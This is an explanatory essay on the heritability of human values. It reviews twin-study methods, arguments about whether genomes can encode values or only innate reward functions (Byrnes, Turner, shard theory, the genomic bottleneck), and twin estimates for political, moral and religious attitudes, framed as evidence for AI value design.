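# Heritable differences in human values as evidence on innate reward and learned values in AI design

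## What is being asked, and how heritability is measured

People differ in how much they value things like God, money, fairness, novelty and the good opinion of their neighbors. Part of that difference is correlated with differences in their DNA. Behavior geneticists, who study how far relatives resemble one another and why, have found the same for almost every human trait they can measure. Eric Turkheimer named this the first law of behavior genetics in 2000, and summarizes it on the Cambridge University Press blog as "Everything is heritable." It is much harder to explain how a difference in DNA becomes a difference in what someone cares about. That question interests some AI researchers as well as psychologists. The brain is the only working example of a learner that ends up with human values, and anyone who wants to give an artificial learner its own values would like to know how much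 of the human ones was present at birth.

A forty-year-old woman goes to Mass every Sunday, gives money to her parish and would be distressed to lose her faith. Her genes might have contributed to that faith in several ways, though nobody supposes that they encode Catholic doctrine. They might have given her an inborn readiness to believe in gods or to defer to authority. They might have made singing with others, or a priest's approval, more pleasant to her than to her brother. They might have made her patient, so that she gives distant rewards more weight. Or they might have given her weak lungs, so that she spent a year of her childhood in the care of kind nuns. Her genes might also have contributed almost nothing, since she had Catholic parents and lived in a Catholic town.

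Which church a person attends and how much it matters to them may well have different sources. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats religious affiliation and party membership as defaults that are set by childhood surroundings and that many people never bother to change. Most of the dispute, however, concerns traits like how strongly people are attached to their religion or party.

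### Reward, learned values and learning dispositions

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning makes the possibilities easier to keep apart. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score, and over many rounds it shifts toward the actions that have led to higher totals. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. For a chess program, it can be as short as "1 for a win, 0 for anything else". This rule gives no points for castling or control of the center, yet a program trained on it comes to seek both because they tend to precede wins.

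In the technical literature, the "value" of a situation is the total reward a learner can expect from then on. A learned value in the everyday sense is a broader idea. It is a lasting preference or goal that someone acquires in their lifetime, such as caring about a church, a political party or honesty.

An animal's reward signals come from its own brain, so textbook diagrams that show reward coming from the environment mislead when the learner is an animal. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the "environment" in these diagrams is everything outside the component that learns from reward, including much of the animal's own nervous system. Sugar, for example, is rewarding because of how circuitry in the brain responds to it. Psychologists use "primary reward" for rewards that bear directly on survival and reproduction, such as food, drink or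 escape from danger.

Other things become rewarding by association. A learner that predicts future reward can treat a rise in its prediction as a reward, before any food or praise arrives. So if a hymn regularly comes before company and a good lunch, its opening bars begin to reinforce whatever the child was doing when they played. Barto identifies this with secondary reinforcement in psychology. It suggests how an innate taste for a few simple things could lead to an attachment to something as specific as a parish.

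Two learners with the same reward function can still learn different things, because the learning process has its own settings. These learning dispositions include the learning rate, curiosity and the discounting of delayed rewards. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives ten steps from now. A learner that discounts by 10 percent per step values it at about 3.5 today, and one that discounts by 1 percent values it at about 9. If both could instead have a reward of 5 immediately, the first would take it and the second would wait, so they would go on to have different experiences. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that attacks AI researchers for neglecting behavior genetics, argued that a brain probably has many such settings, that people probably vary in them, and that small early differences could have enormous effects later.

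### Byrnes's division of the brain

If brains work roughly like this, some part of them has to supply the reward. Byrnes, in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), divides the brain accordingly. His "Learning Subsystem" takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns "from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and experience gradually makes them helpful. In this view, genes still lay down the large-scale wiring and the learning rules, and only the learned content is missing at birth.

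The remainder, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are mostly innate. Some produce behavior without learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Others send reward and other training signals to the learning part of the brain. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel and a human have broadly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social standing, so they learn very different things. The Steering Subsystem does its own sensory processing, such as vision in the superior colliculus, but has no built-in concepts of debt or popularity. A goal such as getting out of debt therefore has to come from innate drives and learned concepts together, though whether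 genes could specify such a concept directly is disputed.

Anatomy gives this picture some support. According to *Time, control, and the nervous system* (2025), the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum are especially good at acquiring new ways of controlling behavior throughout adulthood. They also have more NMDA receptors, which are important for changing the connections between neurons, than circuits in the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord. A neuroscientist's essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Neither observation shows that the cortex starts out with no content, since a region can be flexible in adulthood and still begin life with a good deal of content. The neuroscientist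 is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

### Three accounts of where values come from

On the *genetic-content account*, genes specify particular values directly. The woman at Mass, for example, would have been born disposed to revere a god, and her upbringing would have determined little more than which god.

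On the *innate-reward account*, genes set the reward function and the learning dispositions, while the content of values is learned. Byrnes states this view most clearly in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He argues that people try out many ways of thinking and living over the years and settle into the ones that best suit their innate reward function. Reward functions vary between people in heritable ways, and Byrnes takes this to be a major reason why adult preferences are heritable. Replying to *The heritability of human values*, he imagines a girl whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who grows up without hearing any. She is not authoritarian as a child, but the arguments resonate when she meets them later. Byrnes admits that it is an open question what sort of reward function could have this effect, which leaves a sizable gap in the account.

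On the *cultural-learning account*, people get their values mainly from other people, and innate reward has little influence. The woman is a Catholic because the people she grew up among were Catholics. Byrnes objects that parents have little control over what their child finds rewarding. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts may get that enjoyment thousands of times a day, at exactly the moment of each thought, whereas praise comes a few times a day, often rewards something other than what the parent intended, and may not even please the child. These numbers are only illustrative. The objection is also stronger against the idea that parents train children with praise than against the idea that children copy people they admire, which a defender of cultural learning would mostly appeal to.

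Each pair of accounts disagrees about something one could in principle observe:

- **Genetic content against innate reward.** Separate identical twins at birth and raise them where different ideas are on offer. If genes specify the value itself, both twins should come to hold it. If genes specify what is rewarding, the twins may attach themselves to different objects that offer similar satisfactions, one to a church and the other to a political movement with its own songs, meetings and certainties.
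- **Innate reward against cultural learning.** Follow adopted children into middle age. If innate reward guides them, they should drift toward the values of their biological relatives as they leave home and try more ways of living. If they take their values from other people, they should go on resembling whoever surrounds them.
- **Genetic content against cultural learning.** Raise a child of devout parents among people who have no religion at all. Some form of reverence should appear anyway if genes specify it, and none should appear if the child can only take over what others have.

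Real people may well combine these influences, adopting the church of their town but with a fervor that comes from their innate reward function. The heritability of devotion alone does little to distinguish between the explanations. We would expect it if genes specified the content of values or if they shaped innate reward, and it is also compatible with cultural learning, because genes can affect whom a person meets and imitates.

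### The twin method

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences. Statisticians measure variation as variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the mean. In the simplest model, the total variance is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, and heritability is the genetic part divided by the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* distinguishes this broad measure from a narrow one that counts only additive genetic effects. A gene variant has an additive effect if it raises or lowers the trait by the same amount whatever other variants the person carries.

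Researchers can estimate these shares by studying twins, without looking at any DNA. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs of both kinds and calculate the correlation between twins, which is 1 if twins match perfectly and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. The standard model then divides the variance into three parts. *A* is the additive genetic part. *C* is the shared environment, which covers everything non-genetic that makes children raised in one home more alike. *E* is the non-shared environment, the remaining variation that makes even identical twins from one home differ. Despite its name, *E* includes measurement error and chance events in development.

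Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins resemble each other because of all of *A* and all of *C*. Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins have all of *C* in common but only half of *A*:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves half of *A*, and the rest follows, given that the three parts add up to 1:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose a survey of religious attachment finds a correlation of 0.50 in identical twins and 0.30 in fraternal twins. Then A = 2(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, C = 2(0.30) − 0.50 = 0.10, and E = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Genetic differences are associated with 40 percent of the variance in that sample, the shared home with 10 percent, and everything else with 50 percent. These estimates are sensitive to small errors in the correlations because the formula doubles them. If the fraternal correlation were 0.25, A would rise to 0.50 and C would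 fall to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example for height, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.55, which yield A = 0.80, C = 0.15 and E = 0.05.

The method assumes that identical twins are not treated more alike just because they are identical, that parents are no more alike genetically than random couples, that genes have the same effects in every kind of home, and that genetic effects add up. Douglas Falconer, the geneticist the formula is named after, rejected it because it ignores non-additive effects.

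### Arms and divorce

Genes cause people to grow arms, but the number of arms a person has is hardly heritable. Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles* gives a thought experiment in which everyone in the world has the same DNA. The number of arms would vary only slightly less than it does now, because most people who lack an arm lost it in an accident. *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1996), makes the same point with fingers and toes, then gives an example of the opposite case. When only women in America wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, because the difference between wearers and non-wearers lined up with a difference in chromosomes. When men started wearing earrings too, the heritability must have fallen, though nobody's genes had changed. Block also notes that heritability has no meaning for a single person. An estimate of 0.40 for religious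 attachment therefore does not mean that 40 percent of one person's devotion is genetic.

Divorce is a closer parallel to values. It is a legal act, and in a country that banned it there would be no variation in divorce, so its heritability could not be measured. Where the law allows it, twin studies have estimated its heritability at 15 to 53 percent. In *The Genetics of Partnership Dissolution*, Jørgensen, Cheesman and colleagues (2025) estimated SNP heritability in more than 120,000 Norwegian parents, using population registers to track their separations, whether or not they were married. SNP heritability is based on common DNA variants and is usually lower than a twin estimate. They found it was 9 percent in women and 3 percent in men. Part of the gap from the twin figures may be due to the sample, since every couple in it had a child together and such couples separate less often than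 others.

The Norwegian data also give some idea of how genes affect separation. People whose DNA inclined them toward longer education were less likely to separate, and those whose DNA inclined them toward anxiety, low mood or risk-taking were more likely to. Jørgensen and colleagues cite an earlier twin study that attributed about 30 percent of the heritability of divorce in women, and 42 percent in men, to genes that affect personality. They write that there is no such thing as a "divorce gene". Turkheimer takes the same view in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*. He argues that people who are more alike across all their genes tend to follow similar paths through life, and so more often end up in similar places.

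Some of those paths depend on how other people treat a person. Turkheimer borrows an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society despises red-haired children, starves them and shuts them out of good schools. Genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence there, and a twin study would correctly count their effect as genetic under the definition of heritability. A heritability of 0.40 for religious attachment could likewise reflect genes that affect belief in gods, enjoyment of singing, patience, or a child's lungs, if lung illness leads to a year with the nuns.

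## Arguments about what a genome can write into a brain

In 2022, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner raised an objection to the genetic-content account that doesn't rely on twin data. Genes wire the brain before it has learned anything, so they may have no way to attach a preference to an idea it learns only years later. Turner used the fear of death as an example.

### The inaccessibility argument

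Turner started from an engineering problem. Suppose someone wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The AI will learn what a tree is during training, and the concept will end up somewhere among its millions of adjustable connections. Before training, nobody can say where. The engineer therefore cannot write code in advance that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly. Turner thinks genes face the same difficulty with a brain:

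1. People learn the concept of death. Small children do not have it.
2. The concept forms mostly in the cortex, where the fine connections start out more or less random. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ from one person to the next.
3. Genes build circuits by rules that are in place before this learning happens, such as which type of cell in which region should connect to which other type.
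4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, and so cannot wire that thought to fear.

Byrnes illustrates the second step with the concept of death. Most people probably store this concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimeter, but not in the same individual neurons. Some cultures may have two concepts of death where others have one.

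The argument does not apply to the senses. Cells in the retina sit in predictable places, so genes could wire a crude detector for babies' faces to them and connect that detector to reward. Turner does not dispute circuits of this kind, but he doubts that anyone has an innate circuit for noticing that they are thinking about their family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or dealing with someone of higher status. People care about these things, and Turner infers that they come to care indirectly, through innate rewards for simpler things and the settings of the learning process. This is the innate-reward account.

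The second step is the easiest to attack. Even if no one can predict which neurons will represent a person, the concept might always form in the same place relative to others, with shapes next to edges and people further along. Genes could then specify the concept by its relative position. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop a very different layout of functional areas and still care about other people. This is suggestive, but one commenter pointed out that a different layout on the brain's surface need not mean that the underlying computation is organized differently.

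Turner presented the argument as probable rather than proven. He first put the chance that genes have access to several such mental events at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to another researcher, then lowered it to 3 percent after reading about pecking in newly hatched chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but in the 1950s his critic Daniel Lehrman cited research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced it to movements the chick develops inside the egg. The question interested Turner because either answer would help AI designers. Engineers might copy the method if genes can find learned concepts. Otherwise, people come to care about one another without it, and perhaps an AI could too.

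### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, built the argument into a wider account of motivation that they call shard theory. A "shard" is an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. The person then becomes more inclined to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

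Turner and Pope work through a simpler case in more detail. They suppose a baby has an innate reward for tasting sugar when hungry. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and drink, and the reward makes her more likely to grab the next pouch she sees. Later, when she has some idea of what is in the room, she turns around and finds juice behind her, and the reward also strengthens turning around when she believes juice is there. Eventually she can plan a trip to the refrigerator. By this time she wants juice, and Turner and Pope argue that she does not want the reward signal as such, because the thoughts that preceded each reward were about juice. As an adult she might well refuse to have a wire stimulate her sugar circuit, since she can foresee that she would then drink less juice.

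The same reasoning could explain why people will ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but will not give the price of the shoes to save one far away. Most of their rewards for helping children came from helping face to face, so the habit is strongest in that situation.

Stories like these are easy to construct but hard to test, and they explain less about more complicated emotions. Someone who sends a drunken text may feel embarrassed the next day, and Turner and Pope admit that they do not understand how the brain works out that penalty. When a reader asked about romantic jealousy, Turner replied that he did not know, but guessed that it might come from imitation and memories of ending up alone. Shard theory is one version of the innate-reward account, and it has the same gap that Byrnes concedes in his own version, because nobody has written down the reward function.

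### The size of the genome

A separate argument compares the amount of information in the genome with the amount in the brain's wiring. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, works out the figures. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each. To name the target of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

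10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is around 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every nucleotide described synapses. Zador calls the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". It doesn't apply to very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has ample room to list them all.

Pope took the mismatch to mean that the brain must learn most of its content. But a short program can generate a large structure. Zador himself gives the example of the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which wires up a grid of any size. A genome of *n* bits can specify at most 2ⁿ different brains, a minute fraction of the possible ones, but some of those could still be full of useful innate knowledge. The size argument therefore rules out an innate list of arbitrary connections, but not a complicated pattern that has a compact description.

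In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how far such compression can go. They gave a ten-digit binary label to each neuron in an ordinary neural network that had 636,010 parameters and recognized handwritten digits. A far smaller "genomic" network received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

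The final genomic network had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the network it generated. The generated network classified 94 percent of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for a random network and about 98 percent for a fully trained one. With only 613 parameters in the genomic network, the untrained score was still 79 percent. Shuffling the generated connections reduced performance to chance, so the ability depended on the particular pattern of wiring.

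Compression sometimes slowed later learning. A network that started with an innate ability to recognize digits learned to recognize items of clothing slightly more slowly than a random network did, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. In other cases compression helped. A simulated cheetah that learned from scratch often learned to score well by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Versions that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50 percent.

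The brain would need compression by a factor of several hundred thousand, but the cheetah's network shrank only about fivefold. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks should compress better because the labels that identify neurons grow slowly with network size. Picking out one neuron in 800 takes 10 bits, and picking out one in ten billion takes only 34. Their procedure also copies learned connections back into the "genome", which animals cannot do. Others have since varied the method. The review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome stores a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports much more compressible networks that performed as well as directly trained ones on two further tasks.

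A network that recognizes a 7 at birth has something very like an inborn concept, so these simulations count against the idea that genomes are too small to encode such content. They do not answer Turner's argument, because the digit network's input pixels and ten numbered outputs have fixed positions. Genes could therefore specify a 7-detector without having to connect it to a concept that the brain had learned on its own. Death, however, has no standard appearance on the retina, and a detector for it would need other learned concepts as its input.

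The genome has room for a moderate number of inborn values. If one innate aversion took 10,000 bits to describe, an invented but generous figure, ten thousand aversions would fill less than 2 percent of the genome. Zador, who popularized the argument from genome size, still concludes that most animal behavior is innate. For example, two species of deer mice dig different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Byrnes guesses that the human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to write out, and that everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. On that estimate, innate reward is quite intricate but still far too small to specify each thing a person cares about.

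### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner has misunderstood how evolution works. He argues that genes don't need to "scan" a finished adaptation to produce it. If they did, spines, hearts and retinas could not have evolved. A genetic variant produces a slightly different animal, and if that animal reproduces more, the variant spreads.

The defenders of shard theory replied that this is a point about evolution, while theirs is about development. Evolution can favor people who avoid dying, but their question is what changes in a growing brain when it does. One commenter compared the blink reflex, which can develop by the same steps in every baby, with the desire for dollar bills, which no baby has. Miller's comparison with the heart fails for a similar reason. Earlier steps of development have already fixed the type and position of the tissues around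 a growing heart valve, and the valve never has to connect to something whose location depends on what the animal has learned.

Miller's better argument is that our failure to think of a way for genes to encode an abstract fear is weak evidence that no way exists. Nobody can follow the whole recipe for a finger either, since it involves thousands of interacting genes, but genes still produce fingers. This does not refute Turner's argument, but it makes 3 percent look overconfident.

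Part of the disagreement was about what counts as encoding a fear of death. Miller counts the backward-facing eyes of jumping spiders, which detect predators from behind. Turner accepts that such adaptations can evolve, because the eyes respond to something visible and the spider needs no idea of death. He doubts that observing animals in the wild could settle the matter. If evolution could not give frogs a fear of some danger that leaves no sensory trace, biologists would see the fears frogs do have and probably not notice the missing one.

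Miller also read shard theory as a new blank-slate doctrine, at odds with twin studies that find many values heritable. Pope replied that he would expect genes to account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. The theory limits how genes can influence values but puts little limit on how much they do. Turner gives the example of mathematical skill, which is heritable even though our ancestors are unlikely to have been selected for algebra. Genes might affect the learning rate, or the initial distribution of connections, in whatever brain regions children end up using for mathematics.

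### Heritable wiring in the cortex

Miller's most direct evidence against a random cortex comes from brain imaging. Twin studies using data from the Human Connectome Project, a large effort to map connections in living brains, find heritable differences in wiring throughout the cortex. In one study of connections among 39 cortical regions, genes mattered more than the shared home environment. Other studies find heritable patterns in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers.

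Byrnes replies that only the local connections start out random. He compares the cortex to an untrained image-recognition network. Its designers have already decided which layer feeds into which and that neighboring pixels belong together, but it cannot yet recognize anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he adds that genes can also set the rules for producing output, and that settings such as learning rates may differ between regions and change with age. By his definition, even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would count as learning from scratch.

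Brain imaging cannot decide between these positions, because a scanner measures bundles of many thousands of fibers and the dispute is over individual synapses. Heritable differences between adults' cortexes may also come partly from learning, if genes lead people into different activities that then alter the brain. But Byrnes's definition is so broad that almost no finding about large-scale anatomy could count against it.

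Newborns would provide a better test, because a cortex that has not yet learned anything should contribute nothing useful to their behavior. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who conclude that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But studies of newborns are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

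Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the mouse's hypothalamus and brainstem contain many distinct cell types, while its cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a fairly small set many times. This matters for Turner's third step. Shuvaev and colleagues could give every simulated neuron its own label, but a wiring rule that depends on cell type has few labels to work with in the cortex. A cell's position could supply more labels, so the shortage makes detailed innate wiring there harder but does not rule it out.

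Chen and Macosko interpret the deep regions as the brain's reward function and include compassion, curiosity and embarrassment among its innate drives. They point out that stimulating particular groups of cells can make a rodent thirsty or nauseous, and that stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. These results are good evidence that the regions can produce such feelings, but they do not show what triggers the feelings in ordinary life. A person ashamed of missing Mass, for example, must have learned what Mass is, and that knowledge must somehow reach the circuit for shame.

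### Finding a concept by example

A commenter who disagreed with Turner accepted that no one can predict where a concept will form, but suggested that a mechanism could find the concept by what it responds to. In the commenter's deliberately crude example, genes encode a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain has learned about the world, some mechanism runs through the pictures, finds the neuron that responds to them most strongly, and connects it to reward. The pictures need not define a tree exactly, as long as they single out the tree concept from the brain's other concepts.

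Death would need a different kind of example. It follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. A few such hints might be enough to identify the concept in most brains, even if only some people believe in ghosts. The proposal would also explain why people disagree about unusual cases, since a few examples leave the boundaries of a concept undefined.

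Turner objected that these hints are themselves abstract. Genes that cannot locate "death" will also have trouble locating "unable to do anything". Pope added that children often have to learn from others that death is bad and is not just a long sleep, which would be odd if an inborn aversion attached to the concept once it formed. The aversion also doesn't require a special explanation, because anyone who wants anything can see that death would put an end to it. The commenter partly conceded this last point and agreed that genes probably specify only a few things this way. They still disagreed about whether those few things include anything abstract.

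The proposal works much better when the examples come from the senses. The standard case is imprinting, in which genes lead a chick to follow its mother without containing any description of her. A newly hatched chick has a crude detector for something like a large moving object nearby, which in nature is nearly always its mother. While the detector guides the chick, its brain learns what that particular object looks like, and afterwards the chick follows only that object. If the first large moving object is a person or a glider, the chick follows that instead.

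Signals from inside the body may also connect learned concepts to innate circuits, without any gene specifying where the concepts will be. Another critic of Turner noted that animals had systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. When the sight of an armed stranger causes the older fear system to trigger a bodily response, the cortex learns to predict that response, and soon the thought of the stranger is enough to produce it. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract ideas, which the critic's example does not provide.

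Both mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the innate-reward account, because in each, learning extends an innate response from something simple to something more complex. The stored pictures of trees would be an alternative, because the genes would then contain examples of what the animal ends up valuing.

### Snakes

The fear of snakes is a good place to look for such an alternative. Snakes have threatened primates for tens of millions of years, and a simple visual circuit could detect their distinctive shape and scales. Researchers disagree about what evolved in response. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, a study of infants, describes two possibilities: primates may have an inborn readiness to associate snakes with fear, or they may have a fear of snakes that needs no learning and fades in people who meet snakes safely.

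Most of the evidence from human infants concerns attention, and a baby can be alert to something without being afraid of it. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?* summarizes research in which babies of 8 to 14 months turned toward pictures of snakes faster than toward neutral pictures, and children of three to five spotted snakes faster than caterpillars. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* cites neurons in the macaque thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, that respond selectively to images of snakes. The infants in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* showed increased arousal at snakes and spiders.

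Young monkeys show the difference between attending to snakes and fearing them. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* describes infant bonnet macaques that watch a snake, let go of their mothers and approach it without fear, until their mothers snatch them back. Older juveniles freeze or leap away as adults do. A bias in attention would be enough to start infants learning this fear. An infant that keeps looking at snakes is looking at one when its mother panics, so it has many more chances to connect fear with snakes than with, say, flowers.

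An innate fear could mature late, as sexual desire does, so the monkey evidence does not prove that the fear of snakes is learned. The same source describes snake recognition as innate but latent until the animal has the right experience. Observations of white-faced capuchins also conflict. That source puts their first alarm calls at about 11 months, while *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* cites infants that called at live snakes at one month. The latter review describes the evidence as too weak to prove or reject the theory that primates evolved to detect snakes, while *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* treats innate fear of snakes as well documented in many primates. Snakes are an easy case for genes, so even an innate fear of them would not show that genes can produce an innate fear of death or God.

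Turner's argument therefore makes only a fairly narrow mechanism unlikely, one in which genes directly link an abstract learned concept to a feeling about it. The woman at Mass probably has no such link between "God" and reverence. She could still have been born with rewards for song and for the attention of a powerful figure, and with a tendency to see intentions behind events. Together, these would lead nearly any child to some form of reverence. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge a good song but with no idea how to sing one. Every bird of the species would learn by trial and error to sing much the same song, and biologists would rightly call the song innate.

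The genetic-content account and the innate-reward account are difficult to tell apart by their mechanisms, and one commenter suggested comparing their effects instead. If a genetic variant changed how its carriers felt about seeking power and changed nothing else about them, genes would have control at the level of that concept, however indirectly. If genes work through reward and learning dispositions, a variant should usually shift several values that draw on the same reward. Geneticists do find that most variants affect many traits, which fits the innate-reward account, but this is only weak support because they find the same for bodily traits. It would also be very hard to show that a variant has only one psychological effect.

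## Twin studies of political, religious and personal values

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in people's values is related to genetic differences, whether genes affect those values directly or indirectly. Researchers have compared identical and fraternal twins on questions about God, obedience, tradition and the welfare of strangers, and most estimates of heritability in adults fall between about 30 and 60 percent. Heritability changes with age and is lower for party or church membership than for general political or religious outlook.

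### Estimates from adult twins

Much of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as abstract goals that people rank differently. One of the scheme's two dimensions runs from concern for others' welfare to the pursuit of one's own power and success. The other runs from openness to change to conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security. Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed every published twin study of such values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most of the studies and for most values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, and the shared environment generally had a weaker effect.

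That range is a poor guide to the typical heritability. It omits estimates that were not statistically significant, which tend to be low. The upper end, 86 percent, is hard to believe for an ordinary questionnaire, because it would leave only 14 percent of the variance for environment and measurement error combined.

A common test of political views lists topics such as the death penalty and asks people whether they are in favor. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a large study of twins and their relatives in Virginia, in which the heritability of conservatism was 65 percent in men and 45 percent in women. Whether people describe themselves as liberal or conservative is similarly heritable. Hecker (2012), in *Inheriting our politics part 1*, puts its heritability at almost 60 percent, based on a chart in a review by the political scientists Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott.

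Psychologists also study two broader attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security, and social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy of groups with one's own near the top. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) summarize earlier twin studies of both in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*. These studies attributed 30 to 50 percent of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 10 to 30 percent to the shared environment. For social dominance orientation, they attributed an average of about 30 percent to genes and about 10 percent to the shared environment, which leaves about 60 percent for the non-shared environment.

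Results for moral values are less consistent. Moral foundations theory holds that morality rests on at least five heritable concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Zakharin and Bates (2022) tested the theory in two twin studies with 2,020 people in total, and found significant heritability for two broad groups of concerns, one about individuals and one about holding a community together. But University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology* describes a twin study by the political scientist Kevin Smith and his colleagues that found little sign of heritability, and also found that people's answers were not very stable over time. This instability may help explain the low heritability, because identical twins will not match closely on a test if each twin's own answers change from one occasion to the next.

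Other moral questionnaires give higher heritability estimates. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports a study of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58 percent for an impartial commitment to everyone's welfare and 42 percent for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of twins in early adulthood, concern for the environment was 53 percent heritable and general risk-taking was 50 percent heritable. Values of this kind are therefore about as heritable as ordinary personality traits.

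In *Genetic and environmental influences on religiousness*, Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005) surveyed 273 pairs of male twins with an average age of 33. They attributed 44 percent of the variation in current religiousness to genes and 18 percent to the shared environment, leaving 38 percent explained by neither.

### Why the shared-environment figure can mislead

People tend to marry partners who agree with them. Kandler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. If these couples are also genetically similar, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant gene variants. This makes fraternal twins more like identical twins, and the standard formula wrongly counts the extra similarity as an effect of the home.

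Kandler and colleagues give figures from an earlier German study that show how much similarity between parents could affect twin estimates. After correction for measurement error, the correlations for authoritarianism were 0.88 in identical twins and 0.60 in fraternal twins. The standard formulas give A = 0.56 (additive genetic effects), C = 0.32 (shared environment) and E = 0.12 (nonshared environment). For social dominance, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which give A = 0.08 and C = 0.58. The twins' parents also resembled each other, with correlations of 0.45 for authoritarianism and 0.42 for social dominance. When the researchers took this into account, the estimates for the shared environment fell. Most of the remaining shared-environment effect was specific to the twins' own generation, which suggests that it came from friends and schools more than from parents.

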